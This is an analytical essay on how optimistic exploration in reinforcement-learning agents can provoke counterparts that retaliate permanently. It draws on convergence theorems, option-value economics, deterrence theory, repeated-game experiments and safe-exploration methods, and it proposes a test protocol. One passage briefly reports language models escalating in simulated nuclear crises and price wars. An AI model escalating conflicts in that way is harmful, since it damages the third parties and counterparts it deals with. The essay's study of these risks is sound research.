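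Many papers call the environment *ergodic* instead, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Cohen and colleagues use the word for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other under a suitable policy. The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter definition, which requires every fixed policy to have only one set of states in which the agent can end up.

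The five-round punisher meets the looser condition but not the stricter one. If the state is the number of hostile rounds left, the agent can always reach five by pushing and zero by holding. The stricter condition fails under a policy that pushes only when three hostile rounds remain. An agent that starts in peace stays there, but one that starts with five hostile rounds left counts down to three, pushes, returns to five, and repeats this cycle forever. The permanent punisher doesn't meet even the looser condition, because no action leads from hostility back to peace.

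A designer seldom needs the strict version. Baumann and colleagues note that it is enough for the agent to be able to leave every state and reach the ones where the best policy operates. If the agent provokes its counterpart, this means there must be a way to bring the counterpart back from its most hostile state to a peaceful one.

Resets confine the damage from even permanent retaliation to a single game. Suppose an agent plays 100 games of 1,000 rounds against the permanent punisher, each starting in peace. If it pushes throughout the first game and holds in the other 99, it loses 499.2 once, or about 5 a game on average. This is a sensible way to learn in a simulator. After deployment, however, restarting the agent's software doesn't reset the counterpart. A rival firm will remember last year's price war even if the agent's owner has since installed a new program.

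Theorists often work with simplified assumptions and find that their methods still do fairly well when the assumptions are slightly wrong. For example, a method based on the assumption that noise follows a bell curve usually does only a little worse on real noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming every mistake is recoverable is different, because a method built on that assumption doesn't account for catastrophes and so may fail catastrophically.

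### When the average describes nobody's experience

A reward process is ergodic if averaging over many runs gives the same result as averaging over one very long run. When a run can end in ruin, the two averages differ, and a designer who looks only at the average over many runs may choose the wrong policy.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point for each time step. A direct route takes ten steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trips. On average it makes 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its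 112th trip and keeps earning.

The figure of 89 is misleading because it assumes that the robot starts every trip intact. A designer can correct this without any new theory by adding up the expected points over the robot's whole life. The safe route has the higher expected total for any plan of 23 trips or more.

In other cases, even the expected total can be misleading. In the tutorial's main example, a player starts with 100 and can stake everything on a coin toss each round, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. The expected sum grows by 5 per cent a round, but after two rounds the equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected sum is above 13,000, but the typical player has about 0.5 left. Agents trained on this game with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, also ended with less than they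 started with.

Permanent retaliation is closer to the robot's case. The payoffs add rather than multiply, so the expected total over the whole game includes the loss, but that total doesn't show how unequal the outcomes are. Suppose the counterpart yields with probability 0.7 and otherwise punishes permanently. If the agent pushes constantly, then over many pairs of agent and counterpart, about seven in ten settle at 0.9 a round and the rest at 0.1, for an average of about 0.66.

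A company whose agent deals with a thousand unconnected customers may reasonably care only about the average outcome, but a country with one neighbour cannot. If the customers talk to each other, one provocation may turn them all hostile, in which case the company, like the country, faces a single run.

### An agent that must succeed everywhere will try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that there is little hope of finding an exploration method that keeps its guarantees without assuming every mistake is recoverable, if those guarantees must cover every computable environment. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities.

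The guarantees they examine are lenient. The *value* of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this gap's average over time shrinks to zero. Like Strehl and Littman's measure, both definitions start from the agent's current position, so an agent that has provoked the permanent punisher satisfies them whatever it does next.

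The theorem's one condition on the real environment is the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost continuously.

Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, finite plan would cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach the means of destroying itself, which the paper calls "incapacitated".

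The proof depends on the agent's inability to rule out a hidden reward. Suppose the agent tries some plan exactly ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Another computable environment looks identical until the eleventh try, but gives maximum rewards forever after it. The agent's data are the same in both environments, so it would also stop at ten in the second one and miss the reward. But its guarantee covers that environment too, so it must try the plan an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on forever. If each try has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing the event, the probability that the event never happens falls towards zero.

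The argument applies directly to the permanent punisher in a game that never ends. As long as the agent holds, peace recurs in every round, and a push would certainly end it. The highest payoff is 0.9, so there is no heaven. An agent with the strong guarantee will therefore push eventually. A second theorem extends the result to weakly optimal agents if the opportunities keep recurring in at least a fixed share of rounds.

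One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out. The researcher thought it unlikely that he could fly and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. "Inaccessible" applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones. For example, if a permanent punisher leaves the market and a yielding firm replaces it, permanent hostility becomes inaccessible. The theorem also has no time limit, so it can't be used to predict whether an agent will provoke anyone within 1,000 rounds.

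Ordinary optimistic rules don't succeed in every computable environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) cites an earlier proof that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, which would require its performance to approach the optimum in every such environment. UCB1 and R-MAX are deterministic apart from how they break ties. The paper presents an agent, Inq, that does have this guarantee. Inq explores at random, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain.

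An agent that uses a bonus for a limited time does not need to try everything forever. The argument against such an agent is that UCB1 pushes by round two, as the earlier counts show. The theorem matters more to anyone who hopes a sufficiently clever explorer could learn about any world without taking fatal risks.

An agent can stop exploring if it gives up the universal guarantee. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent, which weighs every hypothesis by its probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the switch never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the very start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and receives 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1 in 103. Another try is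 then worth at most 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the first action, even though it may be missing a larger reward.

### Heaven or Hell, with probabilities

Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a single choice, which they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell them apart, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. In a richer problem, an untried action might lead to either outcome, so the agent risks disaster if it tries the action and may miss a lasting high reward if it doesn't.

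Plaut and colleagues find that earlier research offers two alternatives to assuming that errors are recoverable. The designer can give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe, or the agent can get outside help, for instance from a mentor.

The two-action example is a milder version, because holding gives the agent a known and acceptable payoff. Only push could lead to heaven (0.9) or hell (0.1). If the counterpart yields with probability q and otherwise punishes permanently, then over a long horizon pushing is worth

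0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

a round on average. Since holding pays 0.6, the threshold for pushing, about 0.62 in the 1,000-round game, is exactly 0.625 here. An optimistic rule pushes at any q above zero. At q = 0.01, it gives up a certain 0.6 for an average of 0.108.

For other payoffs, the threshold is

(hold − hostility) / (push − hostility)

where each word stands for the long-run payoff per round. The threshold rises as hostility gets worse. If hostility cost the agent 1 a round instead of paying 0.1, q would have to exceed 0.84. A designer should therefore spend at least as much effort on estimating how bad hostility could be as on estimating the gain from a successful push.

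The designer has to estimate q from what they know about similar counterparts, but the estimate needn't be precise. A designer who is sure that q is below one half can rule out the push without knowing whether q is 0.1 or 0.4.

### What waiting is worth

At q = 0.7 the push passes the test, with 0.66 a round against 0.6, but pushing now may still be a mistake. In the 1970s, economists studied a similar choice: whether to develop wild land, which is permanent, or preserve it and keep the option of developing it later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for putting off an irreversible step.

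Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, with two periods. Someone who expects to learn the truth before the second period can choose the better action in each case. Someone who ignores this prospect picks whichever action has the higher expected payoff and sticks to it. The value of keeping the choice open is the difference:

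average of the best payoffs − best of the average payoffs

This is never negative, and it doesn't depend on dislike of risk. Fisher says that generations of analysts, including himself, have replaced uncertain benefits with their averages.

Suppose the agent will soon learn what kind of counterpart it faces, whatever it does. If it waits, it can push against a yielding counterpart and hold against a punisher. At q = 0.7, this gives

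0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

a round once the truth is out, against 0.66 for pushing now. Keeping the choice open is worth 0.15 a round. Sunstein describes such caution as paying a premium to keep one's flexibility while new information comes in. Here the premium is 0.06 for every round of waiting, the difference between the 0.66 the agent could expect from pushing and the 0.6 it gets from holding.

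In a game of 1,000 rounds, waiting is worthwhile at q = 0.7 even if the agent needs up to 713 rounds to learn the truth. At q = 0.95, the limit falls to 87 rounds, because the agent is then giving up a probable gain to guard against an unlikely loss. An irreversible act can still be the right choice. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which are then weighed against its costs as usual.

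*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail for people who are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. This exception doesn't affect the agent in the two-action example, because it just adds up its payoffs.

A more serious limitation is that information may not arrive on its own. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish *independent learning*, where information arrives without the irreversible act, from *dependent learning*, where only the act produces it. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without clearing the land, but a company that wants to know whether there is oil off the Californian coast has to drill. When learning is dependent, waiting brings no information, which strengthens the case for some development.

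Optimistic exploration treats every problem as one of dependent learning, in which what the agent learns depends on what it does. This is correct for an agent that learns only from its own payoffs, but the loss from discovering the counterpart's type can exceed the value of knowing it. At q = 0.5, knowing the type without having to push would raise the agent's average payoff from 0.6 to 0.75 a round, a gain of 0.15. If the agent has to push to learn the type, it permanently loses 0.5 a round in half of all cases, or 0.25 on average, which leaves it 0.10 a round worse off than if it had always held. Learning that the counterpart punishes is useless by then, because holding no longer yields 0.6.

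Fisher and Hanemann add that the best choice under dependent learning depends on how much development is needed to get the information. A few exploratory wells may be enough. An agent would similarly prefer a small push that reveals the counterpart's type without causing permanent hostility.

### Limited probes, and who decides whether they stay limited

States have often looked for such a move. George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American foreign policy*, studied how challengers get around a defender's threats, using cases such as the Berlin Blockade of 1948. They distinguished a *limited probe*, which the challenger can call off if the defender turns out to be serious, from a *fait accompli*, in which the challenger tries to change the situation before the defender can respond. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, counts Germany's move into the Rhineland in 1936 as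 a fait accompli.

The distinction is useful to a designer because a probe lets the challenger gain information while limiting its losses. But the challenger controls only its own moves, and the defender may continue to retaliate after the probing stops.

Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, model escalation as a game between a challenger and a defender. If the challenger starts a conflict, the defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. The challenger then decides whether to escalate, and if it does so after a response in kind, the defender can still escalate too. The conflict stays limited only if neither side escalates.

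Kilgour and Zagare assume, among other things, that both sides prefer peace to even a limited conflict. Under their assumptions, no limited conflict occurs when each side knows the other's preferences. The challenger either leaves the defender alone or makes a demand that it knows the defender will concede. Limited conflicts arise when the challenger is unsure whether the defender will respond in kind and wrongly expects it to concede. Kilgour and Zagare give the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Korean crisis of 1950 as examples. Their model also assumes two rational players who recognise the same line between limited and all-out conflict, but an exploring agent may not know where its counterpart draws that line.

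A probe cannot be undone if the counterpart treats it as the full provocation. The counterpart may be unable to tell the two apart, or it may have committed in advance to punishing even a small breach. Its tolerance of earlier probes is weak evidence that it has made no such commitment. Levy recounts that Hitler made a series of demands between the Rhineland and the invasion of Poland, each small enough to give the defenders little reason to resist. Britain and France still went to war over Poland.

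In the two-action example, an agent that pushes once to test its opponent and then holds loses little against the five-round punisher but loses heavily against the permanent punisher, although it acts the same way in both cases.

Suppose the agent can also make a small push, which gives a reward of 0.7 in peace. A yielding counterpart ignores it. A permanent punisher usually answers it with five hostile rounds, but with probability r treats it as a full push and stays hostile forever. The agent makes one small push, holds while it watches the reaction, and makes full pushes only if peace continues. At q = 0.5, where a full push isn't worth the risk, this plan beats holding for 1,000 rounds as long as r is below about 0.6. At q = 0.1, r must be below about 0.06, because the agent has much less to gain and is much more likely to be facing a punisher.

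Adding the small push to an optimistic agent's list of actions isn't enough to make the agent use it this way. UCB1 tries every action once before comparing any of them, so it would make the full push within the first three rounds, whatever the small push had revealed.

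## Testing whether an agent provokes

A designer can calculate in advance how often UCB1 will provoke its counterpart, because the rule is a short formula. Most agents are harder to predict. If an agent combines several learning rules or chooses its moves with a neural network, the designer has to run it against suitable counterparts and count the provocations. Researchers have run learning agents in repeated games for decades, and their experiments show where exploration causes trouble and where it helps. These experiments provide little evidence about permanent retaliation, because the counterparts nearly always let the agent recover after provoking them.

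### Counterparts that follow a script

*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) tested two general-purpose learners against variants of tit-for-tat. Two-tit-for-tat and three-tit-for-tat start by defecting and cooperate only after the other player has cooperated two or three times in a row. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

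One learner was Bayesian. It estimated how the opponent would respond to each combination of moves, looked eight rounds ahead and chose the move with the best expected total. The other, called follow-or-explore, chose among 16 fixed strategies, one for each way of responding to the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It usually followed a strategy with a good record but sometimes picked one at random, and it kept each choice for a block of rounds. Over time, the blocks grew longer and the random choices became rarer.

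The Bayesian learner soon cooperated with tit-for-tat and two-tit-for-tat, but it never learned to cooperate with three-tit-for-tat. Three cooperative moves would have lost it 3 points in total, but each later round of mutual cooperation would have earned it 2 points more than mutual defection, putting it ahead by round 5. Over 100 rounds, cooperating throughout earns 291 points, compared with 100 for defecting throughout.

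This learner was optimistic about payoffs. Actual payoffs ranged from 0 to 4, but the learner allowed for the possibility that an outcome it hadn't yet seen would yield 16. This encouraged it to try every outcome until it knew all four payoffs. It still didn't know how the opponent would respond to three cooperative moves in a row, and its optimism gave it no reason to find out. Looking eight rounds ahead, it considered a favourable response too unlikely to justify the attempt. In a stag hunt, where mutual defection is more tolerable, with a payoff of 2 against 4 for mutual cooperation, it failed even against two-tit-for-tat until Poland and Hutter let it look nine rounds ahead.

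Follow-or-explore learned to cooperate with these opponents in both games, though it needed thousands of rounds. In these games, an agent that explored too little got stuck in conflict. But the untried move was the peaceful one, since the two harder opponents began by defecting and the learner had to discover that concessions would end the conflict. A bad trial also did no lasting harm, because three cooperative moves were always enough to restore peace.

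Poland and Hutter describe a harsher environment, in which a player loses nothing while it repeats its first action but loses 1 in every round after it switches. They used this example to explain why their guarantee compares the learner only with what a fixed strategy could achieve from the learner's own position, but they did not run their learners in that environment.

Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, tested UCB1 against opponents that punish, having it choose among whole strategies instead of single moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, UCB1 had 12 strategies and used each one for four rounds before choosing again, so it took 48 rounds to try them all once.

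Among its scripted opponents, Godfather aims for a fair compromise, and Bully aims for the outcome with the highest payoff for itself among those it can enforce. Each tracks the other player's total gain from departing from its target outcome, and plays its most damaging move until later losses have cancelled that gain.

Their punishments are short. In Crandall's prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, and 1 for defecting against a cooperator. A player who defects once against Godfather gains 0.4, and Godfather then attacks until the player has lost that gain plus 0.1. If the player cooperates during the attack, it gets 0 instead of 0.6, so the punishment ends after one round. If it keeps defecting, it gets 0.2 a round, and the punishment lasts two rounds. The player's net loss is 0.2 or 0.4, compared with about 499 for a first push against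 the permanent punisher.

UCB1 was slow to find good strategies. Crandall measured "disappointment", which is policy regret with whole strategies in place of single actions, in ten games with 50 trials each. UCB1 eventually did well against all four scripted opponents, but against at least one of them its average disappointment did not fall below 0.05 a round within 1,000 rounds. Of the four methods, only S reached that level against every scripted opponent. S keeps a strategy as long as its payoffs meet a target and otherwise tends to switch at random. The proof that no method can guarantee zero disappointment uses an opponent that attacks forever unless the player happens to choose the right 100 opening moves, but the experiments included no such opponent.

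### Counterparts that are learning too

UCB1 and the other methods had more trouble with opponents that learned. Against four reinforcement learners, average disappointment rose quickly over the first 50 to 200 rounds and then fell slowly or levelled off. Crandall attributes this to exploration, because a method that cycles through a dozen strategies looks incoherent to a learning opponent, which then cannot work out how to cooperate with it. The opponents in these games did not retaliate on purpose, but the explorer still ended up with low payoffs.

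Crandall's remedy used a different kind of optimism. For most strategies, his algorithm computes a potential, which is what the strategy would earn if the opponent responded in the way the strategy is designed to elicit. It then considers only strategies whose potential meets an aspiration level, which starts high and falls when actual payoffs are lower. With this filter, all four methods, including UCB1, brought their average disappointment over all games and opponents below 0.05 within 1,000 rounds. They still did better than the unfiltered versions after 50,000 rounds.

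The filtered methods explored less at first and chose what to explore by predicting how the opponent would respond. This requires an estimate of the opponent's payoffs, but a rough one was enough. When Crandall added random errors to the estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two filtered methods he tested performed only slightly worse. The filter did cause a delay against Bully, because in some games the best reply was a concession with a low potential. One method did worse with the filter than without it over the first 100 rounds, because it first tried more ambitious strategies that fell short of their potential. Bully forgives such attempts, but an agent that punishes permanently would keep retaliating.

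Crandall and Goodrich (2011) ran the largest comparison, in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*. They entered 17 learning algorithms in tournaments of 12 well-known games, with 300,000 rounds per pairing and 50 repetitions. Their own algorithm, M-Qubed, bases its choice on both players' previous moves and starts every value estimate at the highest possible total, which is 20 with their settings. To limit its losses, M-Qubed becomes more likely to play its safest strategy as its accumulated payoff falls further below what it could have guaranteed itself, and it plays only that strategy once the shortfall reaches a set limit.

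M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616 a round against 0.600 for the runner-up. To find out why, Crandall and Goodrich removed its features one at a time. When each version played a copy of itself, the one without high initial values cooperated least. They also ran evolutionary tournaments with randomly generated games, in which successful algorithms became more common with each generation. Without high initial values, M-Qubed would have almost died out in games where the players' interests coincided or partly conflicted. The high values hurt it in constant-sum games. This fits the theory, since there is no cooperation to discover in such games and openness to compromise only exposes the agent to losses.

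M-Qubed also came first in the prisoner's dilemma, with an average payoff of 0.301. Mutual defection yields 0.2 and mutual cooperation 0.6, so it achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain from cooperating. In two games where each player prefers a different way of coordinating, M-Qubed finished tenth and eleventh, behind algorithms that kept playing for the outcome that was best for them.

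*Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information*, by Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, isolates the starting values more cleanly. It compares 11 algorithms that could not see their opponents' moves. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the three highest-scoring algorithms all began with high expectations. In a game where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes but preferred different ones, the top three all began with random expectations.

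Two details limit what these tournaments can show about provocation. First, in a two-action game, M-Qubed's estimates take about 4,000 rounds to fall from their optimistic start to the level it can guarantee itself, by the approximation Crandall and Goodrich used to set the learning rate. Its success over 300,000 rounds is therefore weak evidence about a game of 1,000. Second, the opponents were also learners that kept adapting, so M-Qubed could usually repair a damaged relationship, though this could be slow with some of them, such as fictitious play.

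The loss limit would not help in the two-action example either. It worked as intended in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew M-Qubed's strategy, where the average payoff started near 0 and returned to the safe 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds. But M-Qubed measures its losses from the payoff it can guarantee itself against any opponent. In the two-action example that is 0.1, the same payoff it would get under permanent hostility, so the limit would never take effect. To detect this kind of damage, the designer has to measure losses from the payoff the agent received during peace.

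### Where exploration earns its keep

An agent that never explores can be easy to exploit. In *Exploitation by Exploration*, Sykulski, Adams and Jennings had pairs of learners play 50-round games 100,000 times. The learners did not know the payoffs in advance and saw them only with random noise. One game was matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Learners that never explored often settled on one side of the coin after a few misleading payoffs. An opponent that used epsilon-greedy exploration learned to take advantage of this and came out ahead at any exploration rate between zero and one half.

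Part of the explorer's advantage came from occasionally losing on purpose. These wins kept the other learner from changing its strategy, so the explorer could keep beating it in most rounds.

The prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual defection gives each player −1 and mutual cooperation gives each 1, produced a different result. When neither player explored, about half the games ended in mutual defection, but in many others noise led both players to believe that cooperating was best, and neither ever checked. With little noise, their average payoff was −0.01, far better than the −1 they would have received if they had known the payoffs. When only one player explored a little, it did better than its opponent. But among learners that tracked the opponent's moves, that player's own payoff was highest when it did not explore at all, which comparing the two players' payoffs would not reveal.

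The damage in these games could also be permanent, even though no player punished another. Sykulski and colleagues show that a learner that never explores may drop an action for good after a few bad payoffs. Such a counterpart could then treat the agent as a permanent punisher would, because it has stopped collecting evidence about the dropped action.

In Poland and Hutter's game of chicken, one opponent gave way only after the other player had defected three times in a row. The Bayesian learner gave up too soon and accepted the weaker role, while follow-or-explore kept trying and ended up with the stronger one. The opponent did not punish failed attempts beyond the rounds in which they happened.

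Optimism has its clearest benefits in teams. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that all receive the same reward. Such agents often settle for a mediocre joint plan, because a better plan looks bad while their teammates are still learning their parts. The remedy is to give favourable outcomes extra weight. In place of the ordinary average of an action's value Q, the agent uses

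(1/β) ln(average of e^(βQ))

where a larger β means more optimism. Suppose a joint plan pays 1 if the teammate does its part, which it does half the time, and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 0.6. The ordinary average of the joint plan is 0.5, so the agent plays safe. With β = 2, the optimistic value is 0.72 and the agent attempts the plan. Zhang and colleagues report that this consistently improved coordination over both ordinary learners and earlier optimistic methods.

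A failed attempt loses such a team a few rounds, and no teammate has a reason to retaliate, since it would be cutting its own reward. The same formula is dangerous when a counterpart does have a reason to retaliate. If push leads with equal probability to a long-run payoff of 0.9 or 0.1, and hold yields 0.6, the agent should hold, because push averages only 0.5. With β = 2, however, push has an optimistic value of about 0.65, so the agent pushes.

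### Escalation without a bonus

Agents can also provoke for reasons unrelated to exploration. In Kenneth Payne's 2026 study, language models escalated in simulated nuclear crises. Another 2026 study placed language models in simulated markets, where a firm could punish a rival's price cut with a price war. The models rarely discovered retaliation unless the researchers put it into the models' experience. Neither experiment tested an exploration bonus. A designer who sees an agent escalate therefore cannot conclude that a bonus is to blame, or assume that removing it will make the agent safe.

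None of the experiments described here measured how often an upper-confidence or bonus-driven agent provokes an opponent that retaliates permanently. Crandall's comes closest because UCB1 played against opponents that punish, but those opponents stopped punishing after a round or two, and Crandall reported payoffs, not the number of provocations.

### A test with five counterparts

A designer can run the missing experiment with the two-action example. The agent plays 1,000 rounds against each of the four scripted counterparts, then against a fifth that learns.

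The learning counterpart needs its own payoffs. Suppose it always receives 0.55 from hostility, while from peace it receives 0.6 when the agent holds and 0.1 when the agent pushes. If it uses fictitious play, it estimates the probability of a push as the fraction of the agent's past moves that were pushes. It then stays peaceful as long as that fraction is no more than a tenth.

This counterpart's reaction depends on when the agent pushes. An agent that pushes in round 2 and holds from then on faces eight hostile rounds. An agent that waits until round 10 can push once without provoking hostility, because one push in ten moves is within the limit. After 100 pushes in a row, an agent would have to hold 900 times to end the hostility.

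The procedure is as follows:

1. Use the exploration settings the agent will have in deployment, and leave its learning switched on.
2. Start each game in peace and don't tell the agent which counterpart it faces.
3. Record the round of the first push, the number of pushes and the total payoff.
4. Start a fresh copy of the counterpart, play hold throughout, then do the same with push. The better total minus the agent's total is its policy regret.
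5. Repeat everything with the exploration bonus switched off.

Step 4 requires a simulator. As Crandall points out, nobody can compute this comparison during play against an unknown opponent, because it depends on how that opponent would have behaved in a different game. Step 5 shows how much of the provocation comes from the bonus. Possibly none of it does, since an agent without optimism pushed the five-round punisher even more often than UCB1 did.

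The table compares three simple agents. UCB1 tries holding first. The second agent pushes until a round yields less than 0.6 and then holds for the rest of the game. The third never pushes.

| Counterpart | UCB1: pushes | UCB1: policy regret | Push until punished: pushes | Push until punished: policy regret | Never push: policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | about 920 | about 23 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
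| Immediate punisher | 36 | 18 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Five-round punisher | 502 | 498.7 | 2 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Permanent punisher | 502 | 498.7 | 2 | 499.2 | 0 |
| Learning counterpart | 502 | 498.7 | 2 | 9.2 | 0 |

UCB1 pushes the learning counterpart so often that peace never returns, and it gets the same record as it does against the permanent punisher. The second agent is nearly perfect against four of the five counterparts and does as badly as possible against the fifth. In each of three games it pushes twice, with regrets of 2.7, 9.2 and 499.2, so the number of pushes alone is a poor measure of the damage.

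Against the permanent punisher, only the round of the first push matters. If it comes in round r, policy regret is

0.5 × (1,000 − r) − 0.3

An agent that first pushes in round 500 loses 249.7. A late first push does not make an agent safe, because the agent may only be exploring slowly, which a longer game would expose. The designer should run a second test several times as long to see whether agents that never pushed in 1,000 rounds still hold.

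The experiments with tit-for-tat suggest one more trial, in which the five-round punisher starts hostile. The agent has to hold for five rounds to bring about peace. An agent trained or programmed to avoid provocation may pass every other part of the test and still be unable to end a conflict that someone else started.

### What caution costs

An agent that never pushes forgoes 300 points against the yielding counterpart, a third of what it could have earned. The designer should report this figure next to the losses from retaliation, because otherwise the test will always favour the agent that does least.

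As in the escalation example, policy regret can also understate how much an agent forgoes by being cautious. Against the learning counterpart, an agent that repeated a cycle of nine holds and one push would earn about 630. The agent that never pushes earns 600, yet its policy regret is zero.

Which agent looks better overall depends on how common each type of counterpart is. Averaged over the five games, policy regret is about 307 for UCB1, 102 for the agent that pushes until punished and 60 for the agent that never pushes. But if nine in ten counterparts yielded and the tenth punished permanently, UCB1's average reward would be about 799 a game, compared with 600 for never pushing. An owner with many unconnected customers might accept one failed relationship in ten for the higher average. That would be hard to defend if each failure harmed someone outside the business, because these totals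 leave out the counterpart's losses.

The tournament results also depend on how the opponents are weighted. Crandall and Goodrich's round-robin weighted every opponent equally, while their evolutionary version gave more weight to successful ones, and the two sometimes had different winners. A designer should therefore publish the result for each opponent and let readers apply their own weights.

### Ways the test can mislead

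Resetting the counterpart between runs makes permanent retaliation look temporary. Over ten runs against a counterpart that retaliates permanently, an agent that stops pushing after its first bad game earns 5,501 if the counterpart is reset each time, but only 1,001 if the counterpart keeps its memory. At least one series of runs should therefore reset the agent but not the counterpart.

An average can look good even when one run is ruinous. Suppose an agent explores so rarely that it pushes the permanent punisher in only one run out of a hundred, at a random point in the game. Its average total is about 597.5, close to the 600 for never pushing. In a test of 50 runs, the number Crandall used for each game, it has a 60 per cent chance of never pushing. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in a hundred contains a push, a tester needs 299 runs without a push. Testers should report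 the worst run and the share of runs with any push, as well as the mean.

The counterparts in the example are also milder and simpler than many real ones. The agent's reward never falls below 0.1 a round, even when the counterpart is hostile. If hostility reduced the reward to -1, a push in round 2 against the permanent punisher would lead to a policy regret of about 1,597 instead of 499. The scripted punishers also react immediately to the first push, which makes the link between push and punishment as easy to learn as possible. A tester can delay the reaction by 50 rounds, or use the counterpart from the escalation example, which tolerates four pushes in a row. The second change needs care, because an agent that explores at random would almost certainly pass a 1,000-round test without learning anything about the danger.

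## Limiting what the agent may try

If a designer rules out push altogether, the agent is safe from the permanent punisher but forgoes 300 over 1,000 rounds when the counterpart would have yielded. Constrained safe exploration tries to lose less than that. The agent stays optimistic about reward but becomes pessimistic about harm, and it may take an action only if the worst harm that the data still allow is under a limit. The rule is to choose the action a with the highest

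R(a) + u_R(a)

among those for which

H(a) + u_H(a) ≤ d

Here R and H are the estimated reward and harm, u_R and u_H are margins for uncertainty, and d is the limit on harm. Harm can be anything the designer wants to cap, such as lost payoff or damage to the counterpart. An untried action has a large u_R, which would lead plain optimism to choose it, but the constrained rule excludes it because u_H is also large.

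### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply this idea to whole sequences of actions. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that the designer has trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, the agent checks whether

C + W(a) < d

where C is the harm so far in the current episode and W(a) is the worst plausible harm if the agent takes action a now and follows the cautious policy from then on. (The full version also discounts later harm.) One cycle might go as follows, with a limit of 1:

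1. The agent has caused harm of 0.4, and its exploring policy proposes a risky action.
2. The agent's model predicts 0.3 of further harm and adds 0.5 for uncertainty. The total is 1.2, so the agent follows the cautious policy instead.
3. After the episode, the agent retrains its model on everything it has recorded, and the margin for uncertainty falls to 0.2.
4. When the same situation comes up again, the total is 0.9, so the agent takes the action and records what happens.

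The model is a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. Between episodes the agent practises inside this model and earns a bonus for visiting situations where the networks disagree. A practice run ends whenever the check would have stopped the agent. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there, which encourages it to look for safe behaviour that earns more.

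Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER kept harm under the limit throughout learning in all five. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, it earned roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy and again stayed within the limit.

SOOPER's check measures the right thing for a push, because W(a) includes the harm that would follow under the cautious policy. Suppose harm means payoff lost below 0.6 and the cautious policy is to hold. If the model allows for permanent hostility, a push in round 2 could cause harm of 499, so any sensible limit would rule it out.

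But the model has to allow for permanent hostility. If all its data come from forgiving counterparts, the networks may all predict that hostility always ends, and the agent would treat that prediction as certain. The safety guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are among those plausible under the model. It also assumes that the dynamics are smooth and never change, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A counterpart with a long memory therefore meets these assumptions only if the state records what it remembers. The agent also starts afresh after each episode, whereas an agent with one lasting counterpart has to learn from a single run without resets, which Wendl and colleagues name as an open problem.

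### A safe set that grows until it meets a red line

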